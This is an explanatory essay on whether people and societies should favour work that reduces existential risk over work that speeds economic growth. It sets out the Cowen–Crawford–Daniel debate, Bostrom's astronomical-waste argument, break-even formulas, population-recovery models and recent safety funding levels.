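# Safety or growth: whether to overinvest in safety early in response to existential risk

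## The choice between safety work and growth work

Someone who wants to do as much good as possible over the long run can work or give money to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects, or to speed up economic and technological growth so that later generations are better off. Economists, philosophers and donors disagree about which should come first. Those who favour safety argue that a society can make up for a period of neglecting growth but can't recover from extinction. They conclude that people choosing now should pick safety, even if that means doing too much of it too soon.

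Rob Wiblin described a real case of this choice when he interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen in September 2018 for *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Wiblin was then research director at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Someone had asked him whether to work on raising economic growth or on preventing a nuclear war or a war between the United States and China. Wiblin said he would almost always recommend preventing such a war, because far fewer people work on that. Cowen shared the worry about nuclear weapons but thought most people have clearer ways to help growth. A donor with a few million dollars to give away faces the same decision.

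### The terms

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny that used surveillance to stay in power forever, one of the dangers Wiblin raised with Cowen. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh also distinguishes extinction from disasters such as depressions and wars because people can rebuild after those.

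*Safety work* is labour or money spent mainly to lower existential risk, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a lethal virus. *Growth work* is labour or money spent mainly to raise output or speed up technology in general, such as campaigning for a reform that lets new firms into a closed market. Many projects do some of both. For example, a faster way to develop vaccines adds to output and also protects against plagues.

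The *hazard rate* is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%.

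Estimates of the actual rate vary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set the present hazard in their simulation at roughly 0.1% a year, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. Natural causes seem to account for very little of this risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of past natural disasters and the survival of other mammals.

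*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. It can be larger than one, so it isn't a probability. If *X* is the cumulative risk, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−*X*). If the hazard is 0.1% a year for 200 years and then vanishes, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 82%. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe eventually happens. Lasting survival is therefore possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for *X* to stay finite.

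*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. A longtermist deciding where to bury nuclear waste gives serious weight to the people it might poison in a thousand years. *Pure time preference* means counting a person's welfare for less only because it comes later. Even at a modest 5% a year, one life today outweighs about 39 billion lives in 500 years, according to the Cato Institute's review of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*. Leigh applies the same rate to the past and finds that Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people now alive. Discounting money is different because a dollar in hand can earn interest. Cowen rejects discounting people's well-being over long periods but does not object to firms discounting their cash flows.

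### How the dispute began

Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* came out in October 2018. In a 2019 summary for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he named sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights as the two things a society should hold on to. His case for growth relies on compounding. If the yearly growth rate is two percentage points higher, income after 55.5 years is three times what it would otherwise have been. For someone who doesn't discount future well-being, that makes the growth rate one of the most important moral questions. Cowen thought that effective altruists, who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers, had given growth too little attention.

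The difficulty is the word "sustainable", since a civilization that destroys itself also stops growing. Eli Dourado raised this problem in Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019) with a gamble that has an even chance of immediately tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilization. The gamble raises wealth by half on average, yet Dourado expected Cowen to refuse it, and asked how averse to such risks a society should be. Cowen answered in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019) that he puts special weight on extinction and would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. He also conceded that his book has no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict. In practice, he thought improving institutions would serve both aims in most of the cases that matter. That may well be right, but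 it gives little guidance to someone choosing between a job in safety and a job in growth.

The argument resumed in May 2021, when Cowen posted an excerpt from a long review of his book in *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021) on Marginal Revolution. The reviewer, who blogs as Applied Divinity Studies, held that delaying growth does very little harm compared with extinction, and asked what that implies for the case for progress. At the end of the month, Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021) compared longtermist effective altruists with the progress studies community, a loose group of people who study what drives scientific and economic progress and want more of it. By his account, both groups think the Industrial Revolution did enormous good and that people often undervalue it, but they have different fears about the future. People in progress studies worry that science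 is slowing down and that growth may soon end. The effective altruists worry about another invention like the hydrogen bomb, perhaps an engineered pathogen or an AI system with the wrong goals.

Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress camp, thought Daniel's description was a good one and posted some questions in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (Crawford, 2021). He pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both camps like the trip and would like to go faster, as long as the car doesn't crash. Those who worry about existential risk think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates. Crawford's side thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to regain speed, with better steering second.

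One commenter improved the analogy by distinguishing a road trip from a permanent move. On a road trip, holiday days are limited, so speed matters a lot, and a driver too careful to visit anywhere has wasted the trip. People who are moving somewhere for good can take their time, because arriving matters far more than arriving early. The commenter thought people in progress studies tend to picture the road trip, while longtermists tend to picture the move.

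### One person's choice and a whole society's

One flaw in the car analogy is that a decision about how to drive applies to all the passengers, whereas no graduate or donor decides for the whole society. What the next person should do, given what everybody else already does, is a different question from how a society should divide its resources.

Crawford's thread shows how easily people confuse the question of whether anyone should work on progress with the question of where more resources would do the most good. He wrote that he was happy to support AI safety and safer laboratories, but couldn't follow the further proposal that nobody should study progress or try to speed it up. A commenter replied that nobody was proposing that. The question was about *marginal value*, the good done by the next worker or the next dollar, and the commenter thought safety had the higher marginal value because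 it was so neglected. The world spends about 2% of its output on research and development. Ord had suggested 0.1% as a reasonable target for reducing existential risk, which would still have been about a thousand times what the world was then spending on it.

Those figures imply roughly twenty thousand dollars of research and development for every dollar spent on reducing existential risk. The true gap is smaller. Ord estimated explicit spending in 2020 at about $100 million a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a great underestimate of what societies give up for safety. It leaves out the output that regulation prevents and the many projects that guard against both small disasters and existential ones. Still, how the world should divide its spending is a different question from what one more person should work on. If the world met Ord's target tomorrow, it would still spend twenty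 times as much on research and development as on reducing existential risk. A person can consistently want that division and advise every talented graduate who asks to go into safety.

Another commenter in the thread made the same point with two hypothetical investments. If one returns 200 per dollar and the other 50, a small donor should put everything into the first until that opportunity runs out. With millions of dollars to distribute, the commenter would spend all of it on existential risk. With trillions, the commenter would not spend all of it that way, but did not know where in between the answer changes.

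### Too much compared with what?

A society overinvests in safety only relative to some benchmark level of spending. People in this debate use three benchmarks, often without saying which one they mean.

The simplest baseline for judging overinvestment in safety is the share of resources the world now spends on it. Spending more than that isn't necessarily a mistake, since the current share may be far too small.

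A more demanding benchmark is the share that an impatient society would choose, one that gives little or no weight to later generations. That share can still be high. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) models people who care only about those now alive and discount even their own future by 1% a year. They face a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. With a standard American value of $10 million per life, their best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on prevention. Jones then varied the assumptions across ten million runs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

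That spread is also why nobody can work out the remaining benchmark, which is the share that would do the most good over the long run. Working it out would require knowing the true hazard and exactly what each safety project would achieve. Without that knowledge, people choosing today will end up above or below the ideal share.

Advocates of safety work use the present share when they advise the next person, because they think so few people do this work that one more is worth a lot. When they say that a society should accept too much safety too soon, they mean too much by the full-information standard, and they claim that erring on the high side does less lasting damage. Advocates of growth differ in their benchmarks. Crawford wrote in the comments under Daniel's post that he is more interested in actual lives than in potential ones, which puts him close to the impatient society. Cowen is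 not impatient in this sense, and his case for growth is a judgement about the present share. He told Wiblin that he endorsed most of what effective altruists had written about existential risk, and that he wrote about growth because "just at the margin" people underestimated it.

### Two opposite charges about risk

Critics of the case for safety also disagree about how large existential risk is, and some say that its advocates overrate it. Daniel reported that some proponents of progress studies put the risk this century much lower than longtermists do. If they are right, safety work has less risk to remove, and growth looks better by comparison.

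Others object that the argument for safety work holds only if the risk is lower than its advocates believe. Preventing extinction is worth so much because survival makes a long future possible, but a long future is very unlikely if the risk stays high. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years, and at 1% only about a hundred. A commenter in Crawford's thread suggested, as one possible reason for preferring growth, that the risk may be "too (unfixably) high" for safety work to be worth it. Cowen, who expects civilization to last centuries rather than millions of years, comes close to this position.

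The two charges concern different periods. Whether advocates overrate the risk depends mostly on the hazard now and in the coming decades, while whether survival leads to a long future depends on the hazard after that. A critic could make both charges without contradiction. An advocate whose case rests on the far future has to answer both, by showing that the hazard is high enough today to be worth reducing and will be low enough later for humanity to last. Wiblin suggested to Cowen that a risk of 1% a year makes surviving this year worth less, but that there is probably also more that people can do to reduce a risk that large.

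## The argument that the next person should choose safety

Anyone choosing between safety and growth has to compare the loss from reaching a good future late with the loss from never reaching it. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) roughly estimated both. He supposed that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, and that each of its roughly 10^13 stars could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, every second of delay means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas a civilization that destroys itself loses everything. He estimated that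 cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, many later writers use Bostrom's phrase to mean the loss from extinction. He meant the loss from delay, which he thought was enormous but smaller than the loss from extinction.

### The premises

Bostrom's reasoning, filled out with what later writers added, comes to six premises:

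1. Future welfare counts as much as present welfare.
2. If humanity gets through the near-term dangers, its future may be very long.
3. Growth eventually levels off, so faster growth now mostly brings later benefits forward.
4. Extinction is irreversible.
5. One more safety worker can lower existential risk by a non-trivial amount.
6. One more growth worker does not lower it by as much.

If all six hold, the next person who wants to do the most good over the long run should choose safety work.

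The first premise requires a zero rate of pure time preference. It also requires that welfare add up across people, so that a happy life counts for no less because many other people are happy too. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold under somewhat weaker versions of both conditions. He also assumed that future lives would be worth living.

The third and fourth premises create the asymmetry between a delay and a permanent loss. The sixth is easy to overlook, but if growth work prevented more catastrophes than safety work, the argument would support choosing growth.

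### The break-even point

Suppose humanity faces a probability *p* of existential catastrophe in the near future. If it survives, it has *T* good years, each worth one unit. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*)*T*. A safety worker who lowers *p* by *s* adds *sT* to this expected value.

A growth worker who brings everything forward by *t* years adds *t* good years, provided humanity's end date stays where it was. People enjoy those extra years only if humanity survives, so the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*t*. Safety work does more good when *sT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which means when

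*s* > (1 − *p*)*t*/*T*.

The formula slightly overstates the value of growth. The growth worker swaps a year at today's level of welfare for a year at the later, higher level, but the formula doesn't subtract the value of the year given up.

If the future lasts a billion years and *p* is small, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If *p* is one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, that reduction is worth twelve million years, because growth brings benefits in fewer of the possible futures. If the future lasts 700 years, the same reduction is worth only about seven years. The table gives the break-even for three lengths of future, with *p* close to zero.

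| Length of the future if humanity survives | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Cut in risk that matches bringing progress forward by one day |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 7 years | 1 in 256,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in 365 million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 365 billion |

The formula requires estimates of *s* and *t*, and good ones are scarce. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2025), Ord suggests that bringing all progress forward by a year may take about a year's effort from everyone alive. World output is about $12,000 per person, so a million dollars pays for about 83 years of average effort. Divided among eight billion people, that effort would bring progress forward by about a third of a second.

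*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $100 of biosecurity spending saves 200 million future lives on average, out of an expected 10^24. At that rate, a million dollars cuts extinction risk by about two in a trillion. In a billion-year future, that reduction is worth about 17 hours of progress, or nearly 200,000 times what the growth money achieves. In a 700-year future, it is worth less than a twentieth of a second, and the growth money achieves about seven times as much. On these figures, the two are worth the same if the future lasts roughly 5,000 years.

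That crossover deserves little weight, because both inputs are rough and a well-chosen project on either side could do many times better than the average. *s* also falls as more people take up safety work. But the example shows that Bostrom overstated his case when he wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If the million dollars spent on safety cut the risk by only one part in 10^18, spending it on growth would do more good, even with a billion years ahead.

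### Averaging over short and long futures

Nobody knows *T*, so a person has to average over possible futures. In the passage that Marginal Revolution excerpted, the blogger Applied Divinity Studies imagined three equally likely futures, in which humanity dies out within 100 years, dies out within 1,000 years, or lasts a million years or more. If we take those round numbers as the actual lengths, the million-year case accounts for 99.9% of the expected years.

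The blogger then assigned a 99% probability to the thousand-year case and 1% to the million-year case, and said that the far future would still dominate. It does, with about 91% of the expected years. But the average length of the future falls from about 334,000 years to about 11,000, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 110 years of progress instead of 3,300. That is still far more than one person could plausibly contribute through a career in growth work.

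Treating *T* as the gain from avoiding a catastrophe may overstate the benefit. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) argues that preventing extinction soon need not make an astronomically good future much more likely. It may mostly lead to futures only slightly better than extinction. On the blogger's timescales, moving one percentage point of probability from the 100-year future to the million-year future adds about 10,000 expected years, while moving it to the thousand-year future adds nine.

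Grilo's worry seems more persuasive for some dangers than for others. Deflecting an asteroid leaves humanity with whatever long-term prospects it had before. Stopping one engineered plague may achieve much less if the same laboratories could soon make another. Thorstad (2023) makes the related complaint in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of the value of safety work often ignore the background risk that remains afterwards.

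### Whether growth levels off

Cowen's case for growth seems to be about compounding rather than about bringing benefits forward. In his summary for Cato Unbound, he noted that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. In the early 1960s South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa, and compounding growth has since made it rich. The gap between a fast-growing country and a slow-growing one widens every year. Crawford objected to the longtermist framing for the same reason in the comments under Max Daniel's post, where he said the question was the growth rate, not accelerating progress by a fixed number of years.

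Daniel replied that the importance of the growth rate depends on how long civilization lasts. If it ends after 500 years, the growth rate matters enormously. Over that time, growth of 2% a year doubles income about 14 times, and growth of 3% doubles it about 21 times. The seven extra doublings make people 128 times richer, which Daniel rounded to 100 times and compared with the difference between the world of 1900 and the world today.

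If civilization lasts for billions of years, faster growth mainly means that the economy reaches its limits sooner. Suppose output can grow a trillionfold before growth stops. That takes about 1,400 years at 2% a year and about 935 at 3%, so the extra percentage point brings the plateau forward by some 460 years. By the break-even formula, in a billion-year future this is worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by one in two million. Achieving it would require raising the whole world's growth rate for centuries, which is far beyond any single worker.

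Physics limits how long growth can continue. Daniel quoted a calculation that, if demand for power keeps growing at its current rate, in 1,350 years humanity will use as much power as the sun produces, and in 2,450 years as much as all the stars in the Milky Way. Matter is also limited, with about 10^70 atoms in our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10^86, so each atom would have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's.

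Settling more of space doesn't remove the limit, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A civilization that has expanded at nearly the speed of light for a million years needs another 260,000 years to double its volume. Growth could continue for a very long time, so "levels off" is a little too strong, but the rate would be far below 2% a year.

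Crawford called this much better than the usual remark that the Earth is finite, but he didn't trust anyone to extrapolate so far. He suggested that people might find a way around the speed of light, or that value might lie in how we arrange things, which would leave room for many more orders of magnitude of growth. He asked whether people who give the far future full moral weight should still discount it because we know so little about it. Daniel thought that anything of moral value probably involves processing information, which takes energy. If our physics were that wrong, he would expect to be wrong about much else, and would have no particular reason to think growth was the right response.

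Daniel has the stronger argument about output, but output isn't the same as welfare. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare. If so, by the end of the 500 years the 21 doublings add one and a half times as much welfare as the 14 do. That is a large difference, but far smaller than the 128-fold difference in output. Cowen partly accepts this, writing that past a threshold of comfort a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. He thinks the reasons are stronger for pluralists, who also value things like creativity and discovery for their own sake.

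### When advancing progress has lasting value

The break-even formula assumes that humanity's end date is fixed. Ord works out what happens with and without that assumption. He draws a curve of the value humanity achieves each year, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress slides the curve to the left. If everything happens one year earlier, humanity skips a year at today's level. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, humanity also gets an extra year at the final level. The gain is then the final level minus today's level, multiplied by the number of years advanced.

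That gain is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value. The value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future. If humanity lasts a million years, Ord finds that advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, but he gives no cost estimates to support this.

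Progress may also bring extinction forward. If discovering some technology soon leads to extinction, advancing all progress by a year brings extinction a year earlier. Humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the end. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord's explanation of this for general readers, compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

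The value of general progress depends on how humanity will end. Faster progress may bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner, but it doesn't change when an asteroid or a supervolcano would strike. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he says explicitly that he isn't calling progress bad. But if faster progress would bring the end sooner, work that speeds everything up uniformly would do harm, and any reduction in risk would be better. Ord's simplest model may be too harsh, because it brings the end forward by exactly as much as everything else. He notes that the advance could be worthwhile if humanity escapes the risk of the year it skips.

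If the end date is fixed, the right-hand side of the break-even formula should include another factor to account for the shape of the curve. This factor is the rise in yearly value between now and the end, divided by the average yearly value. It is about one for a long plateau, two if value rises in a straight line from near zero, and four if value grows with the cube of time. In the cubic case, one percentage point of risk is worth 2.5 million years of delay in a billion-year future instead of ten million, which does little to strengthen the case for growth.

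The exception is value that grows exponentially until the end. Each year of advance then raises the value of all later years by the growth rate, so a long future is no longer a reason to prefer safety. At 2% growth, one percentage point of risk would be worth only half a year of progress, however long humanity lasts. The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially over such periods, for physical reasons like those Daniel gave.

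Crawford's point about growth rates corresponds to what Ord calls a *speed-up*, a permanent change that lets humanity do in 100 years what would have taken 101, in 1,000 what would have taken 1,010, and so on. The gain from a speed-up can grow with the length of the future, so in principle it could compete with preventing extinction. In practice, though, if value stays on a plateau for most of the future, reaching the plateau sooner adds little. And if someone else would have made the same breakthrough later, the first inventor only made it happen sooner. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it may have been a true speed-up.

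In Ord's framework, progress could also rival safety in value if it improved every future year. Making every future year 1% better would be worth as much as multiplying humanity's chance of survival by 1.01. Better moral values might do this if a society's values become fixed at some point and last. Ord concludes that progress would need an effect like this, or an effect on risk itself, to matter more in the long run than reducing existential risk.

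### Whether other work can match preventing extinction

Many philosophers treat extinction as uniquely bad because its effects are permanent. Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The economists Alexandrie and Eden point out that this relies on an assumption they call Recovery, which is that after any lesser catastrophe the population eventually returns to where it would have been. They accept Parfit's ethics and test that assumption against standard population models.

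In their set-up, governments care only about people now alive. They divide a fixed budget among various dangers so that the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of present lives. A philanthropist who cares about all generations can then rank the dangers by their *long-term value ratio*, which is the share of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is one. A plague that kills 10% of people now and leaves future populations 5% smaller has a ratio of a half, so preventing it does half as much good per dollar as preventing extinction. If the plague left future populations 20% smaller, the ratio would be two, and preventing it would do twice as much good per dollar as preventing extinction.

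Whether the population recovers depends on how people decide to have children. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models:

- If social norms set the size of families, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large indefinitely, and the ratio is one for a disaster of any size.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe there is more land for each survivor, incomes rise, people have more children and the numbers return. Here Recovery holds.
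- In the model of the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. With standard parameters, a shock that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the later population by an even larger share. The ratio is highest for shocks of around 35%.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on those percentages, but another of their results needs no calibration. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all machines and buildings. If an economy half the size works just as well per person, wages and wealth per head don't change, and neither do people's reasons for having children. The population therefore stays half as large as it would have been, which again gives a ratio of one. In a later summary, Alexandrie says the result also holds in the Malthusian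 model if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

The same reasoning works in reverse for a project that adds people and capital together. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000 more. It therefore costs about $45,000 to make humanity and its economy larger by one person's worth, and on this model the increase lasts forever. If the future holds 10^24 lives, $100 adds about 2.75 × 10^11 more, over a thousand times the biosecurity figure above.

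Alexandrie and Eden don't believe that number, and they say the project may be politically impractical. The number depends on the Barro–Becker model holding for as long as humanity lasts, through whatever changes technology brings to reproduction. It is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 10^24 lives. Ten billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, would amount to only about 10^17 lives over a billion years. Most of the 10^24 must come from far larger futures, where a growing population is likely to run into the limits of matter and energy. Once it does, the Malthusian model applies and the effect of one extra family today fades. The physics that supports the third premise therefore also supports Recovery. Alexandrie and Eden agree that the case for preventing extinction is stronger if resources eventually limit the population. If fertility stays low, as it now is in many rich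 and middle-income countries, their challenge is harder to dismiss.

Another weakness of the ranking by ratios is that it assumes governments have already spent sensibly on every danger, judged by the interests of people now alive. Advocates of safety work deny this. If governments neglect extinction even by this short-sighted standard, the next dollar spent on preventing it does more good than the ratio implies.

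Donors also can't buy protection against only one size of disaster, an objection raised in the forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which discusses the 2025 version of the paper. Money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild outbreaks, terrible ones and ones that cause extinction. This overlap makes the ranking less clear, whether the money is meant to prevent extinction or smaller disasters.

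Even in a Malthusian world, some work other than preventing extinction has permanent effects, such as saving farmland from irreversible destruction or settling space sooner. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, so we permanently lose about two parts in ten billion of the reachable universe for each year we delay settling space. Unlike the ordinary loss from delay, this loss scales with the size of the future, but it is tiny. At that rate, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 50 million years of delay.

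Little of this supports the case for ordinary growth work. Alexandrie and Eden show that other work may be comparable in value to preventing extinction, but their examples are preventing large wars, adding people together with capital, and securing resources that would otherwise disappear. Someone campaigning to open a closed market would still have to argue that the reform leaves humanity permanently larger or better off.

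### The premises still in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction is irreversible, and physics gives good reason to think that growth will level off, at least in output. The other four premises are more open to dispute.

Crawford's preference for actual lives over potential ones partly conflicts with the first. Daniel suggested that someone could hold both outlooks by treating the long view and the short view as two parties negotiating, with the long view making concessions even when its numbers are vastly larger. He wasn't much drawn to this himself, but he said an argument of this kind was the most likely to get him to give a significant part of his income to something like progress studies.

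On the second premise, Cowen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had once guessed, half seriously, that humanity had "another good 700 or 800 years" left. He has argued that if the future is that short, 600 years of faster growth would be much better for the world, and there isn't enough value beyond them to justify playing safe everywhere. He also distrusts arguments that resemble Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of an immense reward overrides everything else. Crawford is similarly wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large populations. This objection is stronger against someone who claims to cut extinction risk by one part in a trillion than against a society deciding whether to cut it by a percentage point.

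The fifth premise has the least evidence. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* observes that Bostrom stipulated how much a given effort could reduce risk instead of estimating it. Ord's comparison rests on what seems achievable to him. The sixth premise is in doubt because growth might itself make humanity safer. The investor Peter Thiel told an early effective altruism conference that continued stagnation in the rich world leads to apocalypse.

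Applied Divinity Studies found such arguments plausible but not compelling, and thought the details mattered more than the general question. For instance, a cheaper malaria vaccine is very unlikely to bring a dangerous superintelligence closer within a couple of decades. The blogger also suspected that a practical programme for progress would be close to what people worried about existential risk already want, and suggested starting with more visas for scientists in AI and biotechnology.

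## When more safety work would be too much, and why early work may count for more

The case for choosing safety applies to the next person deciding what to work on, and it weakens as more people choose safety. If a few hundred people work on preventing engineered pandemics, a newcomer can take on a project that nobody else has time for, but if ten million do, the good projects already have staff. At some point between those numbers, the next person would do more good by working on growth.

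### The best ratio of safety to growth

Suppose that safety work does *a* ln *S* of good in total and growth work does *b* ln *G*, where *S* and *G* are the labour or money going into each and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of safety work then does the same amount of good, so going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million. The next unit of safety work is worth *a*/*S* and the next unit of growth work *b*/*G*. These are equal when *S*/*G* = *a*/*b*. Below that ratio the next unit does more good in safety, and above it society already has too much safety work.

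The table describes a society with 1,000 safety workers and a million growth workers. For different values of *b*/*a*, it shows how much more good the next person would do by working on safety rather than growth, and how many of the 1,001,000 people should work on safety.

| Good from doubling growth work, compared with doubling safety work | Advantage of safety for the next person | Safety workers at the best ratio |
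|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 times | 500,500 |
| 10 times as much | 100 times | 91,000 |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 9,900 |
| 1,000 times as much | None | 1,000 |

If doubling growth work does 100 times as much good as doubling safety work, the next person still does ten times as much good in safety as in growth. But that advantage is gone after about 8,900 people have switched from growth to safety. This limit matters to a government planning to redirect a hundred thousand graduates, but a career adviser who influences a few dozen people a year can ignore it. Two people who agree on what the next graduate should do can still disagree by a factor of fifty about how many safety workers a society needs.

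Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses the logarithm for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Solving such a problem might take a hundred years of one person's work, or ten thousand, or a million. If each tenfold range is about equally likely, each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same chance of success, so the chance grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. The assumption fails for very small fields, because some problems need a minimum team before anyone makes progress. For growth work, the logarithm is mostly a convenient assumption.

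### Neglect, tractability and talent

Effective altruists call a problem *neglected* if few people work on it and *tractable* if extra work would make real progress. When Wiblin and Cowen discussed careers on Conversations with Tyler in 2018, Wiblin argued for work on preventing war mainly on the grounds that it was neglected. He added that growth work attracts people without moral encouragement because they earn wages and profits from it.

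Cowen said he would definitely recommend work on lowering the risk of nuclear war, and that nuclear weapons were "always the number one issue" for him. But he didn't know what someone who took that advice would do. He thought a president or a member of parliament might have options, and perhaps someone with the right nonprofit, but he wasn't sure that even disarmament was the answer. He found growth work clearer, partly because growth is measurable, so people can tell when they are failing. He wished there were more good ways to lower the nuclear risk and offered to support them through Emergent Ventures, a grant programme he had just started.

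In the model's terms, Wiblin was saying that *S* is small, and Cowen was saying that *a* is small for most people. Both can be right, and a problem may be neglected because nobody can see what to do about it. Cowen himself uses neglect as a test. At Emergent Ventures, he was turning down some good proposals because he expected the applicants to find money elsewhere.

Cowen's doubt that people would know where to begin seems weaker for AI and biosecurity today than it was for nuclear war in 2018. A newcomer to those fields can find training courses, job boards and lists of projects that funders want someone to start, though that doesn't prove the projects work.

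What a person should work on also depends on their talents, which was Cowen's answer when Wiblin asked what one person should do to make civilization last. A commenter replying to Crawford in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* suggested that someone with an exceptional gift for studying progress might be 10 to 100 times more effective there than elsewhere, which could outweigh the average advantage of safety. For example, if safety work is ten times better than growth work for an average person, an economist who is thirty times better than average at growth work but only average at safety work would do more good working on growth.

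Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, gave Crawford another reason to prefer safety. Economic growth expands almost everything, and only small parts of the extra output go to the most dangerous activities and to preventing disasters. Shulman therefore expected work on general growth to affect the chance of catastrophe much less than the same effort aimed directly at the danger.

If the world met Ord's target and spent 0.1% of its output on reducing existential risk, each dollar spent on growth would have to add $1,000 to world output to raise safety spending by one dollar. Campaigns for some reforms may well return more than that, but an ordinary growth project is unlikely to. This calculation does not account for other reasons richer societies might be safer.

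Shulman applied the same standard to work within safety. He thought there was a good case for delaying the parts of synthetic biology that could let people build mass-killing pathogens. But any such effort had to compete with safer laboratories, better law enforcement and support for treaties, so it would have to be narrow too. With AI, he thought finding technical solutions and better policies did more per dollar than a diffuse effort to slow the technology down. He also accepted the model's implication that as safety work expands, its returns fall and most kinds of growth work become more competitive. He was already helping with some research on growth.

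### How neglected safety work is now

The field was tiny when Shulman and Crawford had this exchange in 2021, but it has grown a lot since. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, then to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

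Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders of AI safety. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are guesses.

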